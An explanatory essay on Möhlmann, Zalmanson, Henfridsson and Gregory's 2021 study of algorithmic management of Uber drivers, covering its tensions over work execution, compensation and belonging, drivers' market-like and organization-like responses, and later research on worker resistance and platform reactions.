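# "When Matching Meets Control": the 2021 study of Uber drivers and algorithmic management by Möhlmann, Zalmanson, Henfridsson and Gregory

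## Is Uber a market or a manager? The question behind the study

*Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms: When Matching Meets Control* (2021) is a study of Uber drivers by Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson, Ola Henfridsson and Robert Wayne Gregory. It appeared in MIS Quarterly, a journal of information systems, the study of how organizations use computing. An online labor platform is a company whose app or website connects customers with workers who are usually self-employed. Uber does this for passengers and drivers, and Upwork does it for businesses and freelancers. The researchers interviewed drivers, Uber executives and Uber engineers, and used the interviews to build a theory of what happens when one company's software both finds work for people and supervises them.

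In 2019, Uber's roughly 3.5 million drivers made more than 7 billion trips. Benlian, Wiener and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Management* (2022) that most of these drivers never dealt with an Uber manager in person. Software did most of what a dispatcher or shift supervisor would have done. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of data and algorithms for coordination and control work that managers used to do.

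In its contracts, Uber presented itself as a technology company that provided no transportation, and it called drivers "partners". Its British contract called them "customers" of the app, as Rosenblat and Stark report in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, said of its fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Drivers in California asserted in a class action that they were employees. The label mattered because employees in the United States have protections, such as a minimum wage, that independent contractors lack.

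### How the app organized the work

The best early descriptions of the job date from 2014 and 2015, and Uber has changed many of the details since. In the United States, a person over 21 could drive for Uber after passing a background check and watching a short orientation video, provided they had a license and a car in good condition. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), which studied both Uber and its rival Lyft, reports that new drivers were independent contractors who decided for themselves where, when and how often to drive.

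Once drivers switched the app on, they had fewer choices. A ride request usually went to the closest driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. The screen showed the passenger's name, photograph, rating and location, but not the destination or the fare. Drivers could decline only by letting the time run out, and Uber counted this as a refusal. It expected them to accept most requests, typically 80 or 90 percent, and to cancel few. In San Francisco in July 2015, the limit for cancellations was 5 percent.

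Uber also set the fare. Under their contract, drivers could agree to a lower price with a passenger but not a higher one. Rosenblat and Stark give the example of a minimum-fare trip in Savannah, Georgia, which cost the passenger $5 in September 2015. Uber took a $1 "safe rides fee" and a commission of at least 20 percent on the remaining $4. The driver kept at most $3.20, before paying for fuel and the car.

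During surge pricing, Uber temporarily raised fares in areas where ride requests outnumbered available drivers. Drivers saw these areas as colored patches on a map, but the fare depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's. A driver who went to a zone at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times, or arrive to find that the surge had ended, sometimes because so many other drivers had come for it too.

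After each trip the passenger rated the driver from one to five stars. Uber averaged the driver's last 500 rated trips, and a driver whose average fell below roughly 4.6 risked deactivation, which meant losing access to the app. The threshold varied by city. Drivers who wanted to dispute a rating or a fare e-mailed support staff and mostly received template replies.

### The platform as an intermediary

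Much of this makes sense to an economist through the theory of two-sided markets, which deals with businesses that serve two groups, each of which gains when the other grows. More drivers mean shorter waits, which attract passengers, and more passengers mean less idle time, which attracts drivers. Since neither group will come without the other, the platform has to decide how much to charge each. Charging one group less can pay for itself if it brings in enough of the other.

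On this account, the platform sells an easier way for passengers and drivers to find each other. Without it, passengers stand on the curb looking for a taxi while drivers cruise around looking for passengers. An app that tracks everyone's location can pair them in seconds and take a commission. Surge pricing fits this account because higher fares lead some passengers to wait and some drivers to come out. Uber itself said that its algorithms raised prices to "help the market reach equilibrium". Ratings fit as well, since strangers need some reason to trust each other before one gets into the other's car. Even the pressure on drivers to accept every request has a market rationale, because passengers wait longer when drivers turn down short trips.

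Some evidence suggests that the price signal worked less neatly than this. More than half of the 21 drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed ignored surge pricing when deciding where to go, mainly because it changed too fast to act on. Rosenblat and Stark cite an analysis suggesting that surges mostly moved drivers who were already on the road and brought out few new ones. Neither finding refutes the theory, and interviews with 21 drivers, nearly all part-time, are weak evidence about a pricing system.

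A more basic difficulty is that the theory treats drivers as one of the platform's two kinds of customer, as Uber's British contract also did. It explains a good deal about whether drivers will join and at what price, but much less about how they are supervised. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research on workplace algorithms and found that management and economics scholars had mostly written about efficiency gains, such as better allocation and faster coordination. In their view, this work overlooked the use of algorithms to control workers and the struggle between employers and workers over that control.

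### The platform as a boss

Researchers who study work started with how drivers are supervised. In 2015, Lee and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic management" for software algorithms that take on managerial functions, together with the institutional arrangements that support them. They matched three features of the Uber and Lyft apps to the work of human managers: passenger assignment to making decisions, the surge map to passing on information, and ratings and acceptance rates to reviewing performance.

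The team interviewed drivers in 13 American cities, along with 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 official company posts. They found that some drivers had learned how the software behaved and used this to get around it. One Lyft driver had noticed that the app offered him passengers farther away the longer he waited, so he switched it off and on at traffic lights to keep requests close by. Others who wanted a break without losing a promotional hourly payment parked among other drivers' cars so that no request would reach them.

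On the whole, these drivers were not unhappy with how the app assigned trips. This surprised Lee and colleagues, who suggested that the freedom to choose their hours made up for the lack of choice over passengers. Another possible explanation they gave was that most drivers had never known any other system. One interviewee who also drove a taxi preferred the taxi dispatch system, where he could see all the waiting requests and choose among them.

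Rosenblat and Stark were more critical of Uber. From December 2014 to September 2015, they followed five online forums for Uber drivers, collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers at length. They concluded that Uber exercised significant indirect control over drivers, and that this control depended on unequal information. Uber knew the destination, the fare and demand across the city, while drivers knew only what the app showed them. A driver who tried to log off might get a message that demand was very high in the area, and had no way to check it. One driver complained of being told to expect the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead". Support staff replied that the prediction was based on previous years' data and could never be fully accurate.

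The hourly guarantees are perhaps the clearest case. Uber offered selected drivers a minimum of, for example, $22 or $40 an hour. To qualify, a driver typically had to accept 90 percent of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Some guarantees also required trips to start in a particular part of the city. Opting in was voluntary, but a driver who did so was working something very like a shift. Support staff also warned one driver that turning down ordinary trips to wait for a surge could lead to deactivation, which seems inconsistent with treating drivers as independent businesses.

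The two studies may differ in tone partly because the researchers reached different people. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people who post on drivers' forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than those who do not. Their account of the app's rules is more reliable than any estimate of how many drivers resented them, because the rules applied to everyone who logged on.

Kellogg and colleagues put these observations into a general scheme drawn from labor process theory, which holds that managers try to get as much value as possible from workers' labor while workers defend their autonomy. In 1979, the economist Richard Edwards had divided managerial control into direction, evaluation and discipline. Kellogg and colleagues kept his three functions and identified two mechanisms by which algorithms carry out each.

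| Function | Mechanisms | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: specifying what to do, in what order and by when | Restricting which information and actions are available; recommending the choice the company prefers | Uber analyzed braking and acceleration data to suggest when a driver might need rest |
| Evaluation: reviewing work and finding those who fall short | Recording behavior in fine detail, often in real time; rating workers, often through customers | Uber tracked each driver's share of canceled trips and unaccepted requests |
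| Discipline: punishing and rewarding to secure compliance | Replacing workers quickly or automatically; rewarding them in real time | Drivers with low ratings and acceptance rates could lose access to the app at once |

They also coined the word "algoactivism" for workers' individual or collective resistance to algorithmic control, from private workarounds to organizing and lawsuits. The article is a review with no new fieldwork. Many of its Uber examples come from the two small studies above, so it adds little independent evidence about Uber, but it shows that similar mechanisms operate in warehouses, hospitals and newsrooms.

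Even so, Uber is an unusual case. According to a later review, *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, algorithmic management in most workplaces still relies on human managers to step in, and ride-hailing is one of the rare settings where the system runs without them. The same review credits the concept of algorithmic management with countering platforms' early portrayal of themselves as neutral market infrastructure.

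### Matching and control in one organization

The two literatures describe the same app, and often the same feature. For instance, hiding the destination can improve the market by stopping drivers from refusing passengers bound for certain neighborhoods, but it also leaves a supposedly independent contractor unable to judge whether a job is worth taking. The design of the feature doesn't settle which description is right.

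Möhlmann and colleagues therefore divide algorithmic management into two dimensions. Algorithmic matching brings supply and demand together, and includes dispatch and pricing. Algorithmic control monitors workers and steers their behavior toward the platform's goals. This definition is narrower than the 2015 one because it refers to large-scale data collection on a platform and to learning algorithms, which improve as data accumulate. It is also more balanced, giving coordination the same weight as control.

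A company that does both is neither an ordinary market nor an ordinary firm, and one of the paper's keywords, "meta-organizations", offers a name for it. Gulati, Puranam and Tushman (2012), in *Meta-Organization Design*, define a meta-organization as an organization whose members are legally autonomous and have no employment relationship linking them. It does have a goal at the level of the whole system. Members need not share that goal, which belongs to whoever designed the system. Toyota's network of suppliers is one example and the volunteers who write the Linux operating system are another. (An older literature uses the same word for associations whose members are themselves organizations, which is a different idea.)

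Without employment contracts, the designer needs another way to get people to do things. Gulati and colleagues point to informal authority, which can come from deciding who gets in or from controlling a key technology, and to the bargaining power of a party that others depend on more than it depends on them. They do not discuss Uber, but their description fits it closely. Uber decides who may drive and owns the app, and a driver needs Uber's passengers far more than Uber needs any one driver. A network of buyers and sellers with no designer and no common goal would not count as a meta-organization. Strategy scholars were applying the idea to platforms at the same time. In August 2021, Leiponen, Vasudeva and colleagues introduced a set of articles on *Platform ecosystems as meta-organizations*.

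The concept of a meta-organization fits Uber awkwardly because it assumes that drivers are not employees, which the California plaintiffs disputed. If a court had agreed with them, Uber would no longer have been a meta-organization with respect to those drivers, even if its software had stayed the same. The definition also leaves open whether drivers see Uber as a place where they sell rides or as a company they work for, so researchers had to ask them.

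Möhlmann, who was at Bentley University by 2022, had been asking these questions for some time. In December 2017, she and Zalmanson presented an early version of the work, *Hands on the Wheel*, at an information systems conference in Seoul. The paper used driver interviews and forum data to describe a conflict between drivers' sense of autonomy and the system's need for control. It listed guessing, resisting, switching and gaming as ways drivers regained some autonomy. In 2019, Möhlmann and Henfridsson reported that drivers consistently complained of constant surveillance, dehumanization and a lack of transparency.

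MIS Quarterly received the manuscript on December 20, 2017, ten days after the Seoul conference opened. It went through four revisions before the journal accepted it on November 9, 2020, and it went online on October 14, 2021. Over those years, the argument shifted from autonomy and control to matching and control.

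## What the interviews with drivers, executives and engineers found

The fieldwork took place in New York and London. In a 2019 Harvard Business Review article, *What People Hate About Being Managed by Algorithms*, Möhlmann and Henfridsson reported that it ran from December 2015 to September 2018 and covered 34 drivers, more than 1,000 online forum posts, observation and media coverage. For the 2021 paper, Möhlmann and colleagues also drew on interviews with Uber executives and engineers, but the drivers' perceptions remained the main evidence. Going by these dates, they were still collecting material nine months after first submitting the manuscript and stopped shortly before the first revision.

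That is normal in grounded theory, a method that builds a theory from qualitative data without testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. Researchers label interview passages with short codes, compare passages that share a code, and group the codes into broader categories. They collect more material when a category has too little support. For example, they might code a remark about a puzzling fare as "unclear pay" and later group it with other remarks in a category about compensation. The researchers developed the paper's tensions and responses in this way instead of having drivers pick them from a list.

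The method suits studying how drivers understand their relationship with Uber. It cannot show how common any view or tactic is, because 34 people in two very large cities are too few to support estimates about millions of drivers elsewhere. Möhlmann calls the evidence a "snapshot" in an article for Warwick Business School, where she worked at the time.

Drivers also couldn't see the software, so they could only guess at its calculations, even if their guesses were well informed. Engineers know more about the code and can describe what it is supposed to do, but they may not know what it did to a particular driver on a given night.

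Claims about causes are also hard to support with interviews. Möhlmann and colleagues write that tensions "trigger" drivers' responses. A driver may say that he started driving for Lyft because he resented Uber's pay, but he might have started anyway if Lyft had more passengers in his area.

### Matching and control in a single ride

The paper's definition of algorithmic management, which Benlian and colleagues quote, covers only learning algorithms developed with large-scale data from the platform. Taken strictly, this excludes some of what drivers complained about, such as a rule that removes anyone whose rating falls below a fixed number, because such a rule needs no learning algorithm. Benlian and colleagues add that people often still design and configure these systems, even where software applies the rules to workers without human involvement.

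A single ride shows how the paper's two dimensions, matching and control, work together. Suppose a passenger in London asks for a car on a busy Friday evening in the mid-2010s.

Uber's software first sets a price. Benlian and colleagues count dynamic pricing as matching, but the fare also determines the driver's pay, and Rosenblat and Stark treated Uber's pricing as part of its control over drivers. When surge pricing draws a driver across the city, it is both matching and control.

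The software then picks a nearby driver and sends the request. Although this is the clearest case of matching, it is a match from the passenger's point of view and an assigned task from the driver's. Lee and colleagues had treated passenger assignment as a managerial decision, much like a supervisor giving out tasks. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, draws a similar legal distinction. It regards matching workers with clients as typical of an intermediary and compatible with self-employment, but counts assigning tasks as a sign of direction and control.

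The driver now has a few seconds to respond. If he doesn't, the app can offer the request to another driver, which is still matching. The missed request also lowers his acceptance rate, and he can lose a bonus or his access to the app if the rate is low. This penalty is a form of control because it makes him more likely to take the next request whether or not it suits him.

During the trip, the driver's phone sends Uber his location, which Uber needs to estimate arrival times and plan the next pickup. The phone can also record how he drives, and Benlian and colleagues describe platforms using such data to send drivers feedback and recommendations and, in extreme cases, to reprimand or remove them. If the passenger has chosen UberPOOL, a cheaper service for people going the same way, the software may add a second passenger along the route. This is both matching, because it fills an empty seat,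 and control, because the driver is required to stop for that passenger.

At the end of a ride, the passenger rates the driver. The rating is mainly a means of control, since it evaluates his work and can lead Uber to deactivate his account. It also helps the market by giving the next passenger some reason to trust him.

Matching and control are therefore two uses of largely the same data, not two separate programs inside Uber. This overlap may explain why the paper's abstract exists in two versions. The version on the journal's website places the drivers' tensions "in the context of broad algorithmic control", while another places them in the context of both matching and control. The second wording better fits the paper's title and its theory of how the two meet, which would be largely unnecessary if control alone produced the tensions.

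### Three tensions

Möhlmann and colleagues use "tension" to mean a conflict that drivers experience between opposing features of their work. Each tension involves something drivers value and something they dislike. Including both is the main advance on the 2019 article, which listed complaints about constant surveillance, lack of transparency and dehumanization. Those complaints correspond roughly to the later tensions over work execution, compensation and belonging.

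Work execution is about how drivers do the job. They could choose when and how long to work, and Möhlmann reports in her Warwick article that this let them meet family commitments, study or start a small business. Once they logged on, however, the app tracked them and left almost no room to depart from its instructions, even when those instructions went against a driver's own interest.

UberPOOL made this conflict visible. In *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS, Solman (2017) quotes the researchers as saying that drivers had to accept shared rides or face a ban. Many drivers thought the money did not justify the extra stops. One wrote on the forum UberPeople that he had ignored such requests for a few days and then stopped getting them. He was clearly delighted, and added, "I guess uber thinks they are punishing me." His post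 is good evidence of how he saw his relationship with Uber, but much weaker evidence that Uber's software stops offering shared rides to drivers who ignore them, because he could not find out why the requests had stopped.

Compensation also put drivers in a contradictory position. Surge fares and bonuses offered them the chance to earn more by choosing the right hours and places, as a small business owner might. But to choose well, they had to understand how Uber calculated their pay. The researchers said in their statement that drivers received different commission rates and bonus targets and were "left in the dark" about the calculation. UberPOOL pay was even more complicated. Solman reports that drivers earned a much lower commission on shared rides, then soon afterwards that they kept a higher one, without explaining the difference.

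Some drivers believed that Uber stopped sending them rides when they were close to earning a bonus. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Uber had admitted using behavioral science to get drivers to work longer, as Möhlmann notes. But ordinary gaps between requests could easily look deliberate to a driver who needs two more trips before midnight. The interviews show that this belief affected how drivers felt about Uber, but dispatch records would be needed to check whether it was true.

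The tension over belonging arose because Uber called drivers partners, but they hardly ever met anyone else in the company. Möhlmann describes drivers as lonely and dehumanized. They had no human manager, typically did not know other Uber drivers nearby, and reached an automated phone line when they wanted to dispute a decision. Zalmanson told PBS that they felt they were working for "a system rather than a company". Cameron's *When Your Boss is a Computer Program* similarly describes ride-hailing as work with "no boss, no co-workers".

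Möhlmann goes further and writes that drivers had no community, which is hard to reconcile with her own material. She and her colleagues read over a thousand forum posts and reported that drivers used UberPeople to swap stories and support each other. So drivers did have a community, at least online, but Uber had not provided it and much of the conversation was about how to deal with Uber. It is more defensible to say that drivers lacked colleagues during the working day and a person at the company to talk to.

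### Four responses

Möhlmann and colleagues sort drivers' responses by the kind of relationship with Uber they imply. Drivers treat Uber as one trading partner among several in a market-like response, and as an organization they belong to in an organization-like response. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a later study of Uber drivers, includes a summary in its appendices that lists bypassing and switching as the market-like responses and striking and embracing as the organization-like ones.

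Most drivers in the project also used rival apps such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, and took whichever ride came first, according to the findings Solman quotes. They didn't need to persuade Uber to change anything because they could switch to another app, much as a shopkeeper who buys from several wholesalers can switch between them.

Bypassing means working around the algorithms while continuing to use the platform. It seems to be the same category as "gaming", which Möhlmann gives as her example of a market-like response in Cameron, Lamers and colleagues' report on a 2021 academic workshop. Avoiding the extra passengers on a shared ride would be a typical case, since the driver, like a trader, keeps the profitable parts of the deal and drops the rest.

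Bypassing belongs less obviously with markets. Employees have long worked around rules they disliked, and we don't conclude from this that they see their employer as just another customer. To learn how a driver who bypasses the rules sees Uber, one would have to know how the driver explained it, which is easier to learn from interviews than from trip data.

Striking counts as organization-like because it assumes a lasting relationship that is worth changing. Strikers withhold their work to get better terms from a company they expect to go back to, while a trader who dislikes a price can go elsewhere. Drivers who log off together to push up fares blur the boundary between market and organization here too, because they act collectively, as strikers do, but want a higher price.

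Drivers who embrace the system accept Uber's direction and act as loyal members of the organization. In the workshop report, Möhlmann gives "loyalty" as an example of an organization-like response. Without this category, the theory would cover only drivers who pushed back. This response is probably the easiest to overlook, because a driver who accepts most requests and follows the app's suggestions gives researchers no incident to ask about. He may also comply because he has car payments to make and no other app to use, and only his own account could show whether he is acting from loyalty or necessity.

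Drivers responded to Uber in both market-like and organization-like ways, which suggests that they saw it both as a place to sell rides and as a company they worked for. One would expect this if the same app finds them customers and supervises them. But the study had no comparison group of drivers on a platform that only matched them with customers, so it is difficult to tell how much of the mixture came from the algorithms and how much from other causes, such as Uber's habit of calling contractors partners.

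### How responses return to the platform

In Möhlmann and colleagues' theory, drivers' responses feed back into the platform's system, so algorithmic management and drivers' behavior shape each other. This fits the definition of algorithmic management, in which drivers supply much of the data that the algorithms learn from. When a driver ignores a shared ride, logs off or accepts every request, he leaves a record that Uber can use to predict what drivers will do, change an incentive or detect a workaround.

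Drivers expected Uber to respond to their workarounds. In one forum exchange that Solman reproduces, a driver warned that Uber would find out about people manipulating the system. Another replied that the company already knew, "cos it happens every week", and predicted mass deactivations. If Uber tightens its rules, drivers may feel the original tension more sharply and look for new workarounds. Drivers who embrace the system also contribute to the loop, because Uber can infer from their steady acceptance that its current terms are good enough for at least some people.

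This could happen in at least two ways. A learning algorithm might adjust by itself as new data arrive, or Uber's staff might notice a pattern and rewrite a rule. In the second case, the feedback depends on managers' decisions, even if drivers never meet those managers. Interviews with engineers can show that either kind of feedback is possible, but establishing that a particular tactic led to a particular change would require a dated record of what drivers did and how the app changed afterwards. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* later used 275 app release notes to reconstruct part of such a record.

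### What changed from the 2017 version

Möhlmann and Zalmanson's 2017 conference paper also had four categories (guessing, resisting, switching and gaming), but these were closer to a sequence. Drivers tried to guess the system's intentions and shared their theories on forums. Other drivers who recognized the stories felt what the researchers called "an urge to act", and some then resisted the system, switched to a competitor or gamed the rules.

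Switching kept its name in the 2021 paper, and gaming largely became bypassing. Resisting has no exact successor, though striking covers its collective side. Guessing is no longer on the list of responses, which is reasonable because working out what an algorithm is doing differs from reacting to it. Möhlmann and other colleagues studied guessing separately in a 2023 paper on "algorithm sensemaking", which she describes in the workshop report as a process that helps drivers keep up with algorithmic instructions.

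Embracing is the main addition to the 2017 categories, which were all ways for drivers to regain autonomy and so left out drivers who were content to follow the app. By 2021, the researchers were asking what kind of relationship drivers thought they had with Uber, so contentment was as relevant as revolt. The change makes the theory more complete but also harder to disprove, because drivers who resist, leave, protest or comply all fit somewhere.

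### Advice to companies

In their 2019 article, Möhlmann and Henfridsson recommended that companies share information with workers, invite their feedback, include human contact and build trust. In her Warwick article, Möhlmann argues that a company cannot credibly call people partners while keeping them ignorant of how its algorithms work. She suggests involving workers in the design of these systems and setting up formal communities where they can meet. She also welcomes Uber's "Greenlight hubs", walk-in centers where drivers could get help from a person.

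This advice follows fairly directly from what drivers complained about, but the researchers did not test any of it. Möhlmann writes that it is impossible to say whether such measures would have spared Uber its disputes with regulators. A driver who knows exactly how Uber calculates bonuses can plan his evening better, but he can also find loopholes faster. Companies often give this as a reason for secrecy, and it has some merit, although the drivers in this project found plenty of workarounds without being told anything.

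A more serious doubt is whether better communication would address the cause of the trouble. Alexander Maedche, a contributor to Benlian and colleagues' article, argues that the key problem is platforms' exploitative business models, which their opaque algorithms merely implement. He too wants transparency, but he would extend it to customers, so that passengers could see drivers' working conditions and perhaps pay more for a service that treated drivers better.

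Möhlmann and Henfridsson's advice could ease some of the three tensions more than others. Human contact might help drivers who feel isolated a good deal. Explaining a commission would remove some suspicion about pay, but it wouldn't raise anyone's earnings. Drivers who must pick up a second passenger or lose access to the app would gain no freedom from learning the reason for the rule, unless their feedback could get it changed.

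## Later interview studies and rival theories

In a 2022 article, Benlian and colleagues presented Möhlmann and colleagues' definition of algorithmic management as the one used in information systems research, and they also divided Uber's system into matching and control. Their endorsement was not fully independent, because the article grew out of a panel discussion in Nuremberg at which Möhlmann was one of five speakers.

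Hanna Krasnova, another speaker, connected the Uber study to self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and meaningful relationships. She cited drivers' flexible schedules as a gain in autonomy and their alienation as a loss of connection. These roughly match the study's tensions over work execution and belonging. Neither framework replaces the other, because the theory doesn't list pay as a psychological need and none of the study's three tensions concerns competence.

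By then, algorithmic management was a popular subject. Wood noted in *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory* (2024) that three early studies, including those by Lee and colleagues and by Rosenblat and Stark, had each passed 1,000 citations. But the 2021 paper did not become the standard reference everywhere. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) discusses several definitions but not the one by Möhlmann and colleagues. It does cite Möhlmann, Salge and Marabelli's 2023 paper on algorithm sensemaking.

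Sensemaking is how people work out what a puzzling event means and what to do about it. Workers watch how the app reacts to what they do, infer its rules and try to use them. In research by Heiland that Dasgupta and colleagues summarize, some couriers saw the algorithm as flawed but neutral, while others saw it as a tool of control and distrusted the company. This interpretation is a step between tension and response that the 2021 theory covers only briefly. A driver who gets no requests for 20 minutes may blame a slow evening and wait, or blame Uber and open Lyft.

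### Why some drivers resist and others do not

In *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* (2026), Wiener and Benlian, two of the researchers who had adopted the 2021 definition, joined Jennifer Jiang, Martin Adam and Magnus Mähring in criticizing how their field studies resistance. They object that earlier studies treat every form of resistance as open to every worker and assume that workers resist as soon as they feel constrained. They also object to the assumption that resistance is mainly reactive and aimed at the platform's system in general.

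Much of their evidence came from UberPeople, the drivers' forum. Jiang, Adam and Benlian (2021) had already identified 11 forms of resistance there in *Algoactivistic Practices in Ridesharing*. For the new study, the researchers collected 977,833 posts written between January 2015 and August 2021. They removed duplicates and posts that mostly contained short replies, then kept only those with at least one word about algorithmic management, such as "surge", and one about resistance, such as "strike". This left 21,047 posts, about 2 percent of the total. Software sorted them into topics, and the researchers interpreted each topic from its keywords and its three most typical posts. The theory therefore rests on a close reading of far fewer posts than they collected.

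They also held 22 interviews with 18 American drivers, watched about 23 hours of drivers' videos and used Uber's app release notes to date changes to its system. In September 2022, they showed a draft of the theory to 15 drivers and revised it in response.

The researchers distinguish three practices: self-optimizing, distancing and confronting. Adam explains these practices and the resources workers build up to resist in *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, a University of Göttingen interview about the study.

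| Practice | What workers do | Most relevant resource | Closest response in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-optimizing | Seek gains within the system, for instance by choosing jobs selectively or exploiting loopholes | Knowledge of how the algorithm behaves | Bypassing |
| Distancing | Depend less on a single platform | Alternatives, such as work on other platforms | Switching |
| Confronting | Challenge the platform openly through complaints or collective protest | Documentation, networks and organized groups | Striking |

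These resources can also support one another. A driver who earns half his income through Lyft, for example, can better afford to confront Uber.

One driver's history shows how much earnings could depend on access to knowledge. He started in 2015 and began to mind that the app hid destinations only when Uber cut fares. He then saw on a forum that other drivers were still making money, but they would not explain how in public because they thought company staff were reading. In private groups, he learned to wait with the app off where he expected a surge and switch it on when the surge began. This earned him a decent income for a while. "These things work in small periods of time until the algorithm adjusts," he told the researchers. When the trick stopped working, he could not find another, and he trained for a different job.

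Confronting can take even more preparation. Another driver was taking part in a study that used an app from a cooperative, Driver's Seat, to collect the same data on drivers' trips and earnings that Uber collected. The aim was to prove that Uber exploited drivers, using evidence that few of them could have produced alone.

The criticism of earlier research applies only partly to the 2021 paper. Möhlmann and colleagues did not claim that every driver could switch or strike. In their overview of earlier studies, Jiang and colleagues attribute that assumption to two other studies of ride-hailing, but not to this one. But the 2021 theory doesn't explain why the same tension leads one driver to strike and another to switch. Resources are a plausible answer, since switching is impossible in a town with only one app. The idea of uneven resistance was not entirely new, since Jiang and colleagues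 credit Rahman with finding in 2021 that workers' reactions to an opaque rating system varied with their success on the platform and how much they depended on the work.

The complaint that the 2021 theory treats resistance as a mere reaction is fairer. In the theory, a tension triggers a response, which leaves little room for a driver who studies the app because he enjoys beating it, or who joins three platforms before anything has gone wrong. But Möhlmann and colleagues did not treat all responses as resistance, because one of the four responses they describe is embracing.

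Embracing has no equivalent among the three practices, which is unsurprising given the method. The filter would usually have removed posts by contented drivers, because they would rarely contain words like "strike" or "lawsuit". The researchers also recruited interviewees partly through Rideshare Drivers United, a group that campaigns for drivers. They can therefore use their data to describe how drivers resist, but not to conclude that few drivers are loyal.

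Even so, the study adds a reason for caution about embracing, as Adam points out that workers who do not resist may lack the resources to do so. A driver who accepts every request, for example, might never have got into the private group. According to the same overview, Cameron found in 2024 that both following the app's nudges and manipulating it gave drivers a sense of skill that tied them more closely to the platform's goals. If so, bypassing and embracing are less opposed than the 2021 categories suggest, because pride in outwitting the app may lead a driver to work longer hours for Uber.

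### What managers do about workarounds

The 2021 paper describes a feedback loop in which drivers' responses to the system change the system itself, and testing this required evidence from inside a platform. Dasgupta and colleagues gathered some between July 2023 and April 2024, in 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers in food and grocery delivery. The interviewees included data scientists, engineers, operations managers and a public affairs specialist. Between them they had worked for 10 platforms, but 10 of the 17 had the same current or most recent employer, which narrows the evidence.

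The researchers divide a platform's reaction into noticing, framing and acting. Noticing was difficult because one courier's trick was easily lost among so many orders. Managers often discovered tricks by luck or after a delay, from signs such as an unexplained payment or a courier who completed implausibly many orders. Sometimes they noticed only after couriers across a market had adopted the same trick.

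In framing, managers decided how to interpret what they saw. They usually checked for a fault in their own software first, then tested other explanations. If they suspected that a courier had faked his location, they might check which network his phone was using or ask the restaurant whether he had collected the food. They classed what they found as gaming, fraud or industrial action, taking into account its cost, how widespread it was and local customs. They tolerated some of it, and one manager thought that fraud would normally stay below 1 percent in a healthy business.

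Whether a company acted against fraud depended on its priorities at the time. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his company knew about a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". Platforms later set up anti-fraud teams, although a manager who worked on fraud said that country heads still resisted because they had growth targets.

Platforms could be effective when they did act. One company required couriers to enter a two-digit code from the customer at delivery. The share of orders that couriers marked as delivered but customers never received fell from about 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The same company set a maximum fee, which one manager gave as £45, and this stopped couriers from rejecting orders until the fee rose. The cap also limited the earnings of couriers who had never tried the trick. When some couriers faked their locations, honest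 couriers also faced closer monitoring.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers unwittingly help to build the system that controls them. When couriers exploit a gap in the software, the platform finds and closes it, so the couriers have in effect done unpaid testing.

This study improves on the 2021 account of feedback by showing the part people play in the loop. These managers mostly describe staff who argue about a problem, consult lawyers and then write a new rule. The process is slower and more selective than automatic learning would be, and a workaround may survive for years because nobody notices it or nobody minds. The study also suggests that the loop can favor the platform, leaving workers with fewer options after each round.

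The evidence for this last claim is weaker, and Dasgupta and colleagues write only that workers' options "may" shrink. The managers also described a "cat and mouse" game in which couriers kept inventing new tricks, and nobody measured whether couriers had fewer options in 2024 than in 2019. Managers may also remember successful fixes better than failed ones.

Strikes worked differently. One manager said "the algorithm can't fix that", and his company was willing to talk to unions it considered constructive. Platforms also prepared for strikes by hiding some restaurants from customers when couriers were scarce. One company suspended software updates during a strike because newspapers might have attributed any accidental outage to the strikers. A manager put the direct loss from one strike before Valentine's Day at "13k", which he called "peanuts", though he worried about the effect on investors.

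Adam also contrasts loopholes, which platforms close, with open challenges, which can last longer if they change institutions or regulations. The 2021 theory doesn't capture this difference, because all four responses feed back into the system in much the same way, but its distinction between market-like and organization-like responses is useful here. Engineers can find the pattern that bypassing leaves in the data and block it, whereas a strike involves a demand that someone has to answer. How a response is classified depends partly on the platform. If couriers turned down orders together, managers could treat this as gaming the fee and might cap it, or they could treat it as industrial action and might meet with the couriers.

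### Whether the mixture exists beyond Uber

Weber, Remus and Jong (2025) identified 14 forms of resistance in more than 2 million texts from Reddit forums for food-delivery workers. This resistance is unsurprising because food delivery resembles ride-hailing in many respects. Work that takes longer and varies more from one job to the next is a harder test of the 2021 theory.

In *Algorithmic Management in Limbo*, Robinson, Jarrahi and colleagues (2026) studied 23 digital labor platforms using company documents and 33 interviews with workers. They distinguish management by market, which they associate with matching and autonomy, from management by hierarchy, which they associate with control. They found that platforms combined the two and adjusted the mix to the task. On this view, a platform might reasonably let a web designer decide how to do a job while telling a courier exactly where to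 go and when.

This supports and refines Möhlmann and colleagues' claim that matching and control coexist on online labor platforms. Platforms vary in how much they control workers, and Uber is probably toward the more controlled end because its tasks are short and similar. The tensions may therefore be milder on platforms that give workers more discretion. But Robinson and colleagues' pairing of matching with autonomy does not fully apply to Uber, where a match is also an assigned task.

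### The case that platforms are something new

In *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy* (2021), sociologists David Stark and Ivana Pais argue that platforms are a distinct way of organizing economic activity, not a mixture of established ones. In their account, people contract in markets, command in hierarchies and collaborate in networks, while platforms "co-opt" by using assets and activities outside the company, such as drivers' cars and passengers' opinions.

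They argue that platforms aren't markets because, besides bringing buyers and sellers together for a fee, platforms own the data that both sides generate and set terms that neither side can negotiate. They also argue that platforms aren't networks, because networks depend on trust that partners build through repeated dealings, and a platform replaces this trust with a score that a stranger can read at once.

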